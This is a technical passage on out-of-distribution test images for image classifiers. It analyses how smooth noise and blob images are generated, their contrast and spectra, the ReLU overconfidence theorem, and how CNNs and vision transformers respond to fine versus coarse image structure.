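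How often an image ends up almost one flat colour depends on its size. In a 500-by-375 image at σ = 85, the variation within a channel is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the channel's average, so most images are tinted gradients. In an image a quarter as wide and high, the variation is only a tenth of that standard deviation, and the image is almost one flat colour (author's calculation). ImageNet images are seldom that small, so few of the test files should be this flat.

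"Smooth noise+" prevents the problem by stretching each channel separately, so that red, green and blue all run from 0 to 1. This also raises the contrast by about a tenth at σ = 10 and by a third or more at σ = 85 (author's estimate).

"Smooth color" starts from a random colour $c$ and a random half-width $\delta$ between 0.1 and 0.3. It stretches each channel so that the lowest 2.5% of values fall below $c - \delta$ and the highest 2.5% fall above $c + \delta$. If the values follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is $\delta/1.96$, or between about 0.05 and 0.15. A few extreme pixels can no longer determine the gain, and the contrast no longer depends on the filter size. But in about three quarters of the images, $c$ is close enough to 0 or 1 in at least one channel that the interval from $c - \delta$ to $c + \delta$ extends beyond the scale, and clipping leaves flat areas in that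 channel (author's calculation).

These tests and single-colour images, which have no contrast, together come close to an experiment on contrast. The table gives the percentage of images that Bitterwolf and colleagues' detectors wrongly accepted, with softmax confidence as the score. Contrast generally increases from left to right, though the ranges overlap.

| Network | Single colour | Smooth color | Smooth noise | Smooth noise+ |
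|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B, 224 pixels | 0.0 | 5.8 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| DeiT3-B, 384 pixels | 0.0 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| Swin V2-B | 0.0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 0.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-M, pretrained | 0.5 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| BiT-m, pretrained | 13.5 | 51.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 |

In the first five networks, the error rate rises at every step. For the smaller-input DeiT3, a type of vision transformer, it rises from 0% to 25%. With 400 images per test, differences of less than about four percentage points can be chance (author's calculation), but the larger ones are too big to be chance. EfficientNetV2 and BiT, both convolutional, do worst on smooth color, which has less contrast than the two tests to its right.

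Colour is the most likely complication. Smooth color and the single-colour images cover the whole range of average colours, whereas smooth noise and smooth noise+ mostly stay closer to mid-grey. BiT wrongly accepts 13.5% of the single-colour images but none of the grey ones, so colour clearly affects it. The tests can't show how much of each difference comes from colour rather than contrast.

### Why scaling an input up makes a ReLU network confident

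Hein and colleagues proved that as you multiply almost any input $x$ by a larger and larger factor $\alpha$, the probability a ReLU network assigns to one class tends to 1. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and ordinary layers such as convolutions and pooling.

The proof rests on the fact that such a network is a patchwork of linear functions. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and while none of them switches, every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The on–off patterns divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Multiplying $x$ by a growing $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line from the origin. The line can't return to a convex region that it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one and stays there. From then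 on the score of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If $k$ is the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha \langle v_k - v_l,\, x \rangle - (a_k - a_l)}}$$

The lead of class $k$ over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the exponentials shrink to zero and $p_k$ tends to 1. If the lead over each of nine other classes is $\alpha - 1$, the confidence is 0.23 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.86 at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 10.1$ (author's calculation). The theorem's one condition is that no two classes have identical $v$ in the outer region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

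Dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax, as ODIN does, doesn't help, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. A Bayesian network, which averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights, does somewhat better. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes this as a remedy. However, according to *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the confidence approaches a constant below 1 as $\alpha$ grows, and this constant can still be well above the confidence of a uniform prediction.

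Multiplying pixel values raises an image's brightness as well as its contrast, because it scales the average along with the standard deviation. To change contrast alone, you can write the image as mid-grey plus a pattern and multiply only the pattern. The theorem still applies, because the grey part adds a fixed amount to each of the first layer's sums and can be treated as part of that layer's constants (author's derivation). *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) uses the same step for a network that takes a brain scan and a point in time, where only the time grows.

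Hein and colleagues point out an important limit of their theorem. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. After a full contrast stretch, smooth noise already reaches both ends of that range.

### The scaling experiment

For each of 10,000 uniform noise images, Hein and colleagues searched for the smallest scaling factor at which the network reached 99.9% confidence. With ordinary training, the median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. At a factor of 8.1, the noise has an average value of about 4 and 88% of its values are above 1 (author's calculation), so no camera or image file could produce it.

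They then clipped the scaled images to the range from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%, and the MNIST network 98.7%. Clipping changes the images a great deal, so these results don't show that high contrast causes high confidence within the normal range too. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the pixels in a clipped colour image are pure white. The average pixel value is 0.94, and the standard deviation is 0.19, down from 0.29 in the original noise (author's calculation). Since the contrast has fallen, the high confidence must be related to the brightness or the pattern of scattered specks on white.

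The experiment also included networks trained with ACET, which searches near each smooth noise image for the version with the highest confidence and trains the network to lower that confidence. For CIFAR-100, the median factor was 9.9 both with and without ACET. But after clipping, the ordinary network gave 99.8% of the images a confidence above 95%, while the ACET network gave none of them a confidence that high. The factor needed outside the normal range is therefore a poor guide to confidence inside it.

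The theorem also doesn't cover many newer networks because they contain layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If all the values double, the division cancels the doubling. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network bounded for every input, while networks without one can produce outputs of any size. In small experiments with real networks, outputs continued the trend at the edge of the training data without layer normalisation and levelled off with it.

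A bounded output removes the guarantee of runaway confidence, but confidence can still be high. In a ten-class network, if the output for one class exceeds each of the others by 9.1, confidence is 99.9% (author's calculation), and the bound can easily be higher than that. The proof also concerns networks that predict a number rather than a class.

### Contrast within the normal range

At zero contrast, smooth noise around mid-grey is a plain grey image, so the network gives it the same confidence as plain grey. The theorem applies at contrasts far beyond those of any real image. Between these extremes, increasing the contrast moves the image from one linear region to another, and confidence can rise or fall at each crossing. The effect of contrast on real images therefore has to be measured experimentally.

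*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason to expect low confidence at low contrast. Kang and colleagues found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to move towards the single prediction that would do best if the network couldn't see the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction gives every class the same probability. In networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, unfamiliar inputs produced smaller signals in the later layers, so the networks' built-in constants largely determined the output. Reducing contrast weakens the signal at the input and might have the same effect. But Kang and colleagues obtained their result by rotating images or adding noise, and added noise, if anything, raises an image's contrast. Their result depended on how well the image's features matched the network's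 weights. They also report exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool the network.

Changing the contrast of a photograph leaves the shape of its power spectrum, and hence its smoothness, unchanged. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports a 16-category test in which the accuracy of three networks fell from between 84% and 94% at full contrast to near chance at 1% contrast. Only VGG-16 stayed above chance, at 17.5%. As contrast fell, all three networks increasingly favored a few categories, which fits the idea that built-in constants largely determine the output at low contrast. However, a network that always gives the same answer can do so with any level of confidence.

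Training strongly affects how sensitive a network is to contrast. According to *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019), earlier studies had found that networks lose accuracy at about 20% contrast, but training on photographs of varied contrast made networks almost insensitive to it, even at extremely low levels. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) suggests a mechanism in which the first few layers even out differences in contrast before passing the signal on. This pattern was clearer when the network was confident. A change in contrast that affects one classifier may therefore barely affect another with the same architecture but different training.

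*Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) comes closer to the question by testing an OOD detector. Its experiments reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs to 0.5 and 0.1 of the original and, separately, raised their brightness by factors of 2 and 2.5. The detector flagged more images as OOD after either change. However, the detector didn't use softmax confidence, and faded photographs still contain objects, unlike smooth noise.

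### An experiment that would separate contrast from smoothness

No one seems to have published a test, through 2026, that measures softmax confidence on smooth noise at several fixed levels of contrast. Such a test would be simple to run. You would start with Gaussian noise, whose values stay normally distributed after blurring, and blur copies of it at σ = 1, 1.5 and 2.5, keeping one copy unblurred. The filter should wrap around at the borders so that every pixel has the same variance. You would then set each channel's mean to exactly 0.5 and its standard deviation to 0.03, 0.06 or 0.12. This makes twelve combinations of smoothness and contrast, all with the same average colour.

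A standard deviation of 0.12 is close to the highest that works without clipping. The ends of the scale are then 4.2 standard deviations from the middle, and about one raw image in twelve has a value beyond them, so you would discard it and draw another (author's calculation). Raw uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.29, which smooth noise can't reach without losing its bell-curve distribution, so the comparison requires lowering the contrast of the raw noise.

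If the mean maximum confidence changes with the filter size at a fixed standard deviation, smoothness itself affects confidence. If it changes only with the standard deviation, any difference in confidence between ordinary raw and smooth noise comes from the contrast rescaling. Repeating the experiment with channel averages of 0.4 and 0.6 at the two lower contrasts would show the effect of brightness.

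The existing NINCO images allow a check that takes less work. Contrast varies by chance among smooth noise images with the same filter size, so you can measure the standard deviation of the pixel values in each file and see whether images with more contrast get higher confidence. With about 67 images per filter size, this would reveal a strong effect but could easily miss a weak one.

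## Blob images

Blob images are made by applying a threshold to smooth noise, which turns its clouds into bright shapes with sharp outlines on a black background. A contrast stretch, by comparison, makes the clouds stand out more without changing their shape.

### The recipe

Bitterwolf and colleagues give the recipe in full and credit it to Hendrycks and colleagues:

1. Set each colour value of each pixel to 1 with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise to 0.
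2. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter.
3. Set every value below 0.75 to 0 and leave the others as they are.

For each image they pick σ at random from 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.

The two constants have to be close together because blurring pulls every value towards the average of the noise, which is 0.7. The threshold lies just above that average. If only half of raw values were 1, as in Rademacher noise, the same threshold would leave about 0.4% of the pixels at σ = 1.5 (author's calculation).

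The filter size used for the original blobs is harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the blobs only as "amorphous shapes with definite edges". In *Dataset Card for Blobs for OOD Detection*, Dadalto shares a ready-made set credited to them, but gives no recipe and refers readers to the paper. The best clue is the code of Dadalto's detectors library, which cites Hendrycks and colleagues' code, has the same 0.7 and 0.75, and blurs with a σ of 1.5. That makes 1.5 a reasonable guess for the original, though the library's recipe may differ from the original one.

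The same uncertainty applies to colour. The detectors code blurs red, green and blue separately, but this depends on a setting that is easy to miss. By default, SciPy's Gaussian filter runs along all three axes of an image array (height, width and colour). The library that detectors uses, scikit-image, wraps this filter and adds an option for colour images, according to its documentation on pydocs.

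Blurring across colours would make quite different blobs. At σ = 1.5, green would have a correlation of 0.86 with both red and blue. The shapes in the three channels would mostly overlap, producing pale shapes with coloured fringes instead of separate red, green and blue ones. Only about 19% of the values would pass the threshold, compared with 28% when the channels are blurred separately (author's calculation). Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify in their paper which kind they used. The figures below are for separate channels.

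### How much survives the threshold

In a 32-by-32 channel with a σ of 1.5, the raw values have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The filter leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by $4\pi\sigma^2$, or about 28, so the standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.086. The threshold is 0.05, or 0.58 standard deviations, above the mean. About 28% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 288 of the 1,024 pixels stay bright.

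A larger filter gives a smaller standard deviation, so the fixed threshold turns more of the image black. The author calculated the values in the table. The last two columns give the average length of the bright and black stretches along a row of pixels.

| σ | Standard deviation after blurring | Threshold, in standard deviations above the mean | Pixels that stay bright | Bright stretch | Black stretch |
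|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.086 | 0.58 | 28% | 4.4 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.77 | 22% | 5.3 | 19 |
| 2.5 | 0.052 | 0.97 | 17% | 5.9 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 1.16 | 12% | 6.4 | 46 |
| 3.5 | 0.037 | 1.35 | 9% | 6.8 | 71 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 1.55 | 6% | 7.2 | 110 |

Making the filter 2.7 times as large makes the clouds in smooth noise 2.7 times as wide, but in blob images it makes the shapes only 1.6 times as wide and the gaps between them ten times as long. The filter size in a blob recipe therefore mostly controls how much of the image is empty.

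These figures apply to the middle of an image. At the borders, scikit-image repeats the outermost pixel by default, which raises the variance to 2.4 times its mid-image value at an edge and 6 times in a corner. In a 32-pixel image at σ = 1.5, this increases the share of bright pixels from 28% to about 30% (author's calculation).

### Counting the shapes

Standard results for Gaussian random fields (random images whose values follow a bell curve) give the expected number of shapes and the length of their outlines. Let $u$ be the threshold in standard deviations above the mean, and $A$ the area in pixels. With the correlation that a Gaussian filter produces, the expected number of shapes minus the number of holes in them is

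$$N = \frac{A}{2\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{u\, e^{-u^2/2}}{(2\pi)^{3/2}}$$

and the expected length of all the outlines is

$$L = \frac{A}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\, e^{-u^2/2}$$

For the 32-by-32 channel at σ = 1.5, $N$ is about 7 and $L$ is about 204 pixel widths. A single disc with the same area as all the shapes together would have an outline of only 60 pixel widths, so the bright area is quite broken up. The formula for $N$ ignores the image border, which is long relative to the area of a small channel. Counting the shapes that the border cuts through raises the number to about 11 (author's calculation).

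Holes are subtracted from the count, so a shape with one hole counts as zero. When the threshold equals the mean, $u$ and $N$ are both 0. Bright and black areas are then equally common and equally tangled, with as many holes as shapes on average. When the threshold is 0.58 standard deviations above the mean, the image looks more like separate islands on a black background, though some are still long and branching.

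At σ = 4, the same channel would have about one shape of roughly 60 pixels, and quite a few channels would be entirely black. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this filter size only on larger images.

### What thresholding does to the spectrum

The bright areas are nearly flat. At σ = 1.5, their values average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04, because few pixels are far above the threshold. At their outlines, values jump from 0 to at least 0.75 between adjacent pixels. The difference between bright and black pixels accounts for more than 99% of the variance in a channel (author's calculation).

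This brings back fine detail that the filter had removed. A sharp step contains every frequency, with an amplitude that falls as $1/f$ and a power that falls as $1/f^2$. In a two-dimensional image, a straight edge has all of this power in one direction, at right angles to itself. The outlines of the blobs run in every direction, so their power is spread around a circle whose circumference grows with $f$. That adds another factor of $1/f$. At high frequencies, the power spectrum of a blob image is therefore approximately

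$$P(f) \approx \frac{h^2}{4\pi^3} \cdot \frac{L}{A} \cdot \frac{1}{f^3}$$

where $h$ is the height of the jump, 0.75. The filter size and the threshold affect this tail only through the length of the outlines, so no choice of σ makes it fall faster than $1/f^3$.

Smooth noise has no such tail, so at 16 cycles across a 32-pixel image, blobs at σ = 1.5 have more than eight million times the power of smooth noise with the same σ and variance. The next table, which the author calculated, shows how the variance is spread across octaves in a 32-pixel image.

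| Cycles per image width | $1/f^2$ image | Smooth noise, σ = 1.5 | Blobs, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | – | 8% | 6% |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 46% | 34% |
| 4 to 8 | 25% | 25% | 27% |
| 8 and above | 25% | 0.4% | 18% |

The last figure is approximate. About half of it comes from detail too fine for the pixels to represent, which appears in the image as jagged outlines.

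A blob image is closer to the idealised photograph in this table than smooth noise is, but the match gets worse with more pixels. Under a $1/f^3$ law, each octave has half the power of the one below it, whereas in a typical photograph all octaves have about the same power. A slope of 3 is 2.6 standard deviations steeper than the average for outdoor photographs (author's calculation). An image 32 pixels wide has only one or two octaves in which the difference could show, while one 500 pixels wide has several more.

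The shape of the spectrum also doesn't show the most important effect of thresholding, which is to create edges. No linear filter can create edges from random noise. Blob images have outlines and smooth noise doesn't, so blob images can test whether a classifier becomes confident when given outlines that belong to no object.

### Blobs compared with other test images

The author calculated most of the figures in this table. The correlations for photographs are those of an idealised image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum.

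| One channel, 32 × 32 | Uniform noise | Smooth noise, σ = 1.5 | Blobs, σ = 1.5 | CIFAR-10 photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of adjacent pixels | 0 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Correlation of pixels 4 apart | 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Average brightness | 0.50 | about 0.5 | 0.23 | about 0.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | about 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

Blob images have pixel correlations close to those of the idealised photograph, so a detector that compared only neighbouring pixels would have trouble distinguishing the two.

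Blob images can be distinguished from photographs by their brightness and contrast. They are less than half as bright as an average photograph and have nearly twice its contrast. They also have much higher contrast than smooth noise, so comparing the two does not test the effect of edges alone. A larger filter makes blob images darker and lowers their contrast. At σ = 4, their average brightness is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.18.

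In blob images, about 12% of neighbouring pixel pairs in a channel differ by 0.75 or more, compared with 6% in uniform noise and practically none in smooth noise (author's calculation). These large jumps are scattered at random in uniform noise, but in a blob image they join into continuous curves, which makes them look like the outlines of objects.

The colours are also unlike those of photographs. With independent channels at σ = 1.5, about 37% of the pixels are black, 44% are red, green or blue, 17% are yellow, magenta or cyan, and 2% are nearly white. At σ = 4, 83% are black and almost all the rest are red, green or blue (author's calculation). Few photographs consist of pure colours on black, though fireworks and neon signs perhaps come closest. If a classifier gives blobs low confidence, the cause might be these colours rather than the meaningless shapes.

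Like blob images, photographs of textures show a pattern without a scene around it. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same classifiers on both. Their texture images come from the Textures collection, which Bitterwolf and colleagues describe as 5,640 images of objects that show one of 47 patterns. Unlike blobs, texture photographs have real lighting, correlated colours and detail at many scales.

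Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 texture photographs by hand and found that 25.6% of those they could judge showed an object from one of ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the "striped" pattern, for example, often show a zebra. Earlier researchers had removed four patterns that overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "honeycombed", but about 20% of the remaining images still showed such objects. High confidence on a texture photograph can therefore be correct, whereas on a blob image it is practically always a mistake.

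### The same recipe on larger images

Blob recipes specify filter sizes in pixels, so the pattern gets finer relative to the image as the image gets larger. The author calculated the values in the table, where the number of shapes is again the count of shapes minus the count of holes.

| Image size | σ | Shapes per channel | Average bright stretch, as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1.5 | 7 | 14% |
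| 64 × 64 | 1.5 | 28 | 7% |
| 224 × 224 | 1.5 | 350 | 2% |
| 500 × 375 | 1.5 | 1,300 | 0.9% |
| 500 × 375 | 4 | 170 | 1.4% |

The first row is a few large shapes, any of which could pass for the silhouette of an object. The fourth is closer to coarse coloured grain. Hendrycks and colleagues used blobs to test classifiers for 32-pixel images, 64-pixel images and full-size photographs of scenes. If they used the same σ for all three, the tests were rather different. The detectors library makes 224-by-224 images by default, so someone who uses it for an ImageNet classifier gets about 350 small shapes per channel.

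In the tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues, shrinking and cropping a 500-by-375 file for a network with 224-pixel inputs leaves about 740 shapes per channel at σ = 1.5 and 100 at σ = 4. Shrinking also softens the outlines and reduces the average bright stretch at σ = 1.5 from 4.4 pixels to 3.0 (author's calculation). The blob files have the same formats as random ImageNet files, nearly all of which are JPEGs. JPEG compression commonly stores colour at half the resolution of brightness, which would blur the outlines of red and blue shapes only a few pixels wide.

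Reproducing the 32-pixel pattern on a larger image requires a lower threshold as well as a larger filter. For a width of 500 pixels, σ would have to be about 23, and the standard deviation after blurring would be only 0.0055. A threshold of 0.75 would then be nine standard deviations above the mean, and everything except perhaps a strip along the border would turn black. A threshold of 0.703 would again be 0.58 standard deviations above the mean and leave 28% of the pixels bright (author's calculation).

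The NINCO tests are also limited in what they can show about edges, because the blobs and smooth noise differ in more than their outlines. The filter sizes are 1.5 to 4 pixels for blobs and 10 to 85 for smooth noise. If a detector accepts more blobs than smooth noise, the reason could be the outlines, the finer pattern, the black background or the stronger contrast. To isolate the effect of the outlines, you would blur the same random pixels with the same filter, threshold one copy and stretch the pixel values of the other, then match their average brightness and contrast.

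Some images called blobs are drawn directly rather than made from noise. *I Walk the Line* (2026), a study of how vision transformers group parts of an image into objects, has a dataset of such shapes named Blobs. Points placed around a centre at slightly irregular angles and random distances define each outline. The size of each shape is therefore a parameter, whereas in blobs made by thresholding smoothed noise it depends on the filter, the threshold and chance.

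## How smoothness changes what a network responds to

Many image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, whose filters slide a small grid of weights across the image and compute a weighted sum at every position. Later layers combine these sums over increasingly large areas. Smoothing weakens signals that depend on differences between neighbouring pixels and strengthens those that depend on averages, so raw and smooth noise of the same contrast can produce quite different inputs to the last layer.

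### Differences and averages

The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. If the image has standard deviation $s$ and adjacent pixels have correlation $\rho$, the response has standard deviation

$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

In raw noise $\rho$ is 0, so the response is 1.41 times the image's contrast. At σ = 2.5 the response is only 0.28 times the contrast, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal.

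Pooling layers have the opposite effect. A pooling layer replaces a block of values with a single one, often their average. In raw noise, the 64 values in an 8-by-8 window largely cancel out, and their average keeps one eighth of the contrast. Neighbouring values in smooth noise rise and fall together, so less of the contrast cancels. For a window $n$ pixels wide, the share that survives is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-(i-j)^2/4\sigma^2}$$

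The author calculated all the values in the table relative to the image's contrast. The photograph is the idealised 32-pixel image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum.

| | Raw noise | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 | Blobs, σ = 1.5 | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of neighbours | 1.41 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Average of an 8 × 8 window | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.72 | about 0.46 | about 0.45 |
| First row divided by second | 11 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

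Smooth noise at σ = 1 has a balance of fine and coarse signals close to that of a photograph. Raw noise is far too fine, and smooth noise at σ = 2.5 is almost five times too coarse. The filter sizes that Hein and colleagues use therefore produce noise ranging from a photograph-like balance to one that few photographs have.

In actual tests, the images also differ in contrast. With the usual stretch, the edge filter's response has a standard deviation of about 0.41 for raw uniform noise, 0.09 at σ = 1 and 0.04 at σ = 2.5, compared with 0.16 for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Noise at σ = 2.5 therefore gives a network only about a quarter of a photograph's edge signal, but about as much coarse variation, as measured by 8-by-8 averages (author's calculation).

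Trained filters are more complicated than a subtraction, but any filter's response to raw noise, where the pixels are independent, has a standard deviation of $s$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The arrangement of the weights doesn't matter, so an edge detector and a scrambled copy of it respond equally strongly. They respond differently to smooth noise, because the strength of the response then depends on whether neighbouring weights add up or cancel.

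### Why raw noise images may all get the same answer

The average output of a ReLU unit placed after the edge filter measures how much edge the image contains. Among 32-by-32 images of Gaussian noise with equal contrast, this average varies by about 3% for raw noise, 6% for noise smoothed at σ = 1 and 15% for noise smoothed at σ = 2.5 (author's estimate).

Deep layers combine many averages of this kind. In raw noise, each average is close to its expected value in every image, so all the images should produce nearly the same features, which are the numbers the last layer uses to compute the class scores. The network should then be nearly equally confident on all of them, and a detector should accept almost all or reject almost all. Smooth noise images have a few large clouds in different places, so their features should differ more, and a detector is more likely to accept some and reject others.

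This is an argument from averages, not a measurement. A trained network can amplify small differences, and a cluster of features on the boundary between two classes would still be split. If the argument is right, 10,000 raw noise images give much less information than one would expect from their number. Retraining could also move the whole cluster across a detector's threshold, changing the error rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

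The measurements partly support the argument. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million raw noise images to a small convolutional network that classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. The network labelled most of the noise images as 8s. When Borji and Lin averaged the noise images with the same label, the averages for the digits 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. Matching real digits to these averages identified 25.8% of them correctly, where guessing would get about 10%. Faint chance patterns in raw noise therefore influence the predicted class, even though one class dominates.

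Structure in the noise doesn't guarantee more varied predictions. In another experiment, Borji and Lin built a million noise images from Gabor wavelets, small striped patterns that fade out at the edges, with weights based on those that reproduce CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet-152 assigned the images to 436 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ResNet-101 assigned them to 461. DenseNet-201 used only two classes, and GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put all million images in a single class. Some of this narrowing may have come from a mismatch in size, because the images were 32 pixels wide and the networks had been trained on 224-pixel images. The class counts also don't measure confidence, which can vary within a class.

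*Mahalanobis++* reports that noise tests can produce fairly small feature norms (the lengths of feature vectors) in most ImageNet models, while the unfamiliar photographs in NINCO often produce larger norms than ImageNet photographs do. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) repeats the older expectation that unfamiliar images in general have smaller norms. The *Mahalanobis++* results support that expectation for noise but not for photographs. They cover noise as a group, so they don't show whether smoothing raises or lowers the norm.

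No study through 2026 seems to report how much confidence on pure noise varies between training runs of the same network. Such a study would need only a few copies of a network, trained from different random starting weights, and one fixed set each of raw and smooth noise images. If the argument above is right, confidence should vary more between the copies on raw noise than on smooth noise.

### Stored statistics and patches

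Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation. During training, this layer subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. In normal use it applies stored averages and standard deviations from the training photographs, so it preserves the difference between noise and photographs. If an edge channel is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 for photographs, its standard deviation would be 1.7 for raw noise of the same contrast, 0.8 for noise smoothed at σ = 1 and 0.35 at σ = 2.5 (author's calculation).

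A lack of edges can therefore also affect the output. In a later layer, a channel that adds up edge signals may have a positive stored average. On smooth noise its input is close to zero, so subtracting the average gives a negative value. The next layer receives that value at every position, as it would for a patch of clear sky.

If the software runs a noise test in training mode by mistake, a batch normalisation layer computes its statistics from the noise. In a batch made up only of noise, it rescales the edge channel to a standard deviation of 1 whatever the filter size, which removes much of the effect the test is meant to measure. Layer normalisation always uses the current input, so it can cancel an overall change in signal size. But it keeps the proportions between fine and coarse signals, so smoothness can still affect a network that hardly responds to contrast.

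A typical vision transformer instead cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers with a single linear step. Self-attention layers then mix the patches by taking weighted averages. Averaging the pixels in each patch of raw noise keeps only 6% of the image's contrast, so nearly all the variation is inside the patches. For the smooth noise of Bitterwolf and colleagues, shrunk to this input size, the patch average keeps between 82% and almost 100%, so each patch is close to a flat colour and most of the variation is between patches. If attention weighted all 196 patches equally, it would reduce independent differences between them to about 7% of their size (author's calculation), so a transformer should also respond similarly to different raw noise images.

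According to *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025), several studies have found that self-attention mainly captures low frequencies and convolution mainly high ones. Transformers might therefore respond more to smooth noise and less to raw noise than convolutional networks do, but they don't simply discard fine detail. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested how well the internal signals of three transformers predict the share of an image's power in each of twelve frequency bands. Two were versions of CLIP, which learned to match images with text, and the third was DINOv2, which learned from images alone. For each network, they fitted a linear predictor on 8,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000.

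Just after the patch step, the correlation between predicted and actual power was about 0.4 to 0.6 in the lowest band and roughly half that in the next. It was higher in the middle layers for every band, then fell towards the output. Fine detail may still be present at the start despite the weak result there, because Kitessa and Zhao averaged the patches before fitting the predictor, which cancels fine patterns that differ from patch to patch. Linear signals are also poorly suited to measuring power, because swapping a pattern's light and dark parts changes the sign of the signal but not the power (author's inference). The higher correlations in the middle layers show that later steps make information about fine detail easier to read out. The experiment used only photographs, so it doesn't show how the networks respond to noise.

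### Which frequencies networks depend on

The best-known test of frequency sensitivity adds a faint striped pattern to photographs and measures how often the network makes a mistake. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports this test for stripes of many frequencies and directions, all of the same strength, and plots the error rates as a heat map. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were both highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, though the published ImageNet map covers only frequencies up to about 31 cycles per image width in each direction.

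Training with added Gaussian noise, or with images altered to fool the network, made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) notes that Tsuzuku and Sato also described these patterns in 2019.

In one experiment, Yin and colleagues came close to comparing smooth and raw noise at equal contrast. They filtered Gaussian noise to keep only low or only high frequencies, rescaled it to a fixed strength and added it to CIFAR-10 photographs. With the smoothest noise, which had at most one cycle per image width in each direction, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the two specially trained networks. With high-frequency noise, the specially trained networks did far better than the ordinary one. Whether smooth noise disturbs a network more than rough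 noise therefore depends on the network's training, at least when the noise is added to a photograph.

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) removed parts of the spectrum instead of adding noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs filtered to keep only the frequencies below a limit, or only those above it, and tested it on the unfiltered photographs.

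| Limit, in cycles per image width | Accuracy after training on frequencies below it | Accuracy after training on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Smooth noise at σ = 2.5 has about 97% of its variance below 4 cycles. Frequencies in that range are enough for the network to classify most photographs correctly (chance accuracy is 10%). Blurring noise this much therefore leaves most of it in a range the network can use.

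High frequencies can carry enough information to classify an image, although they look almost useless in this table. Wang and colleagues show eight photographs that an ordinary network classified correctly from the frequencies above 12 cycles and incorrectly from the rest. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. Yin and colleagues give stronger evidence, with ImageNet networks that reached 50% accuracy on images so severely high-pass filtered that a person could hardly see anything in them. Those networks were both trained and tested on filtered images, while the networks in the table first encountered low frequencies during the test. Low frequencies can thus easily drown out the information in fine detail.

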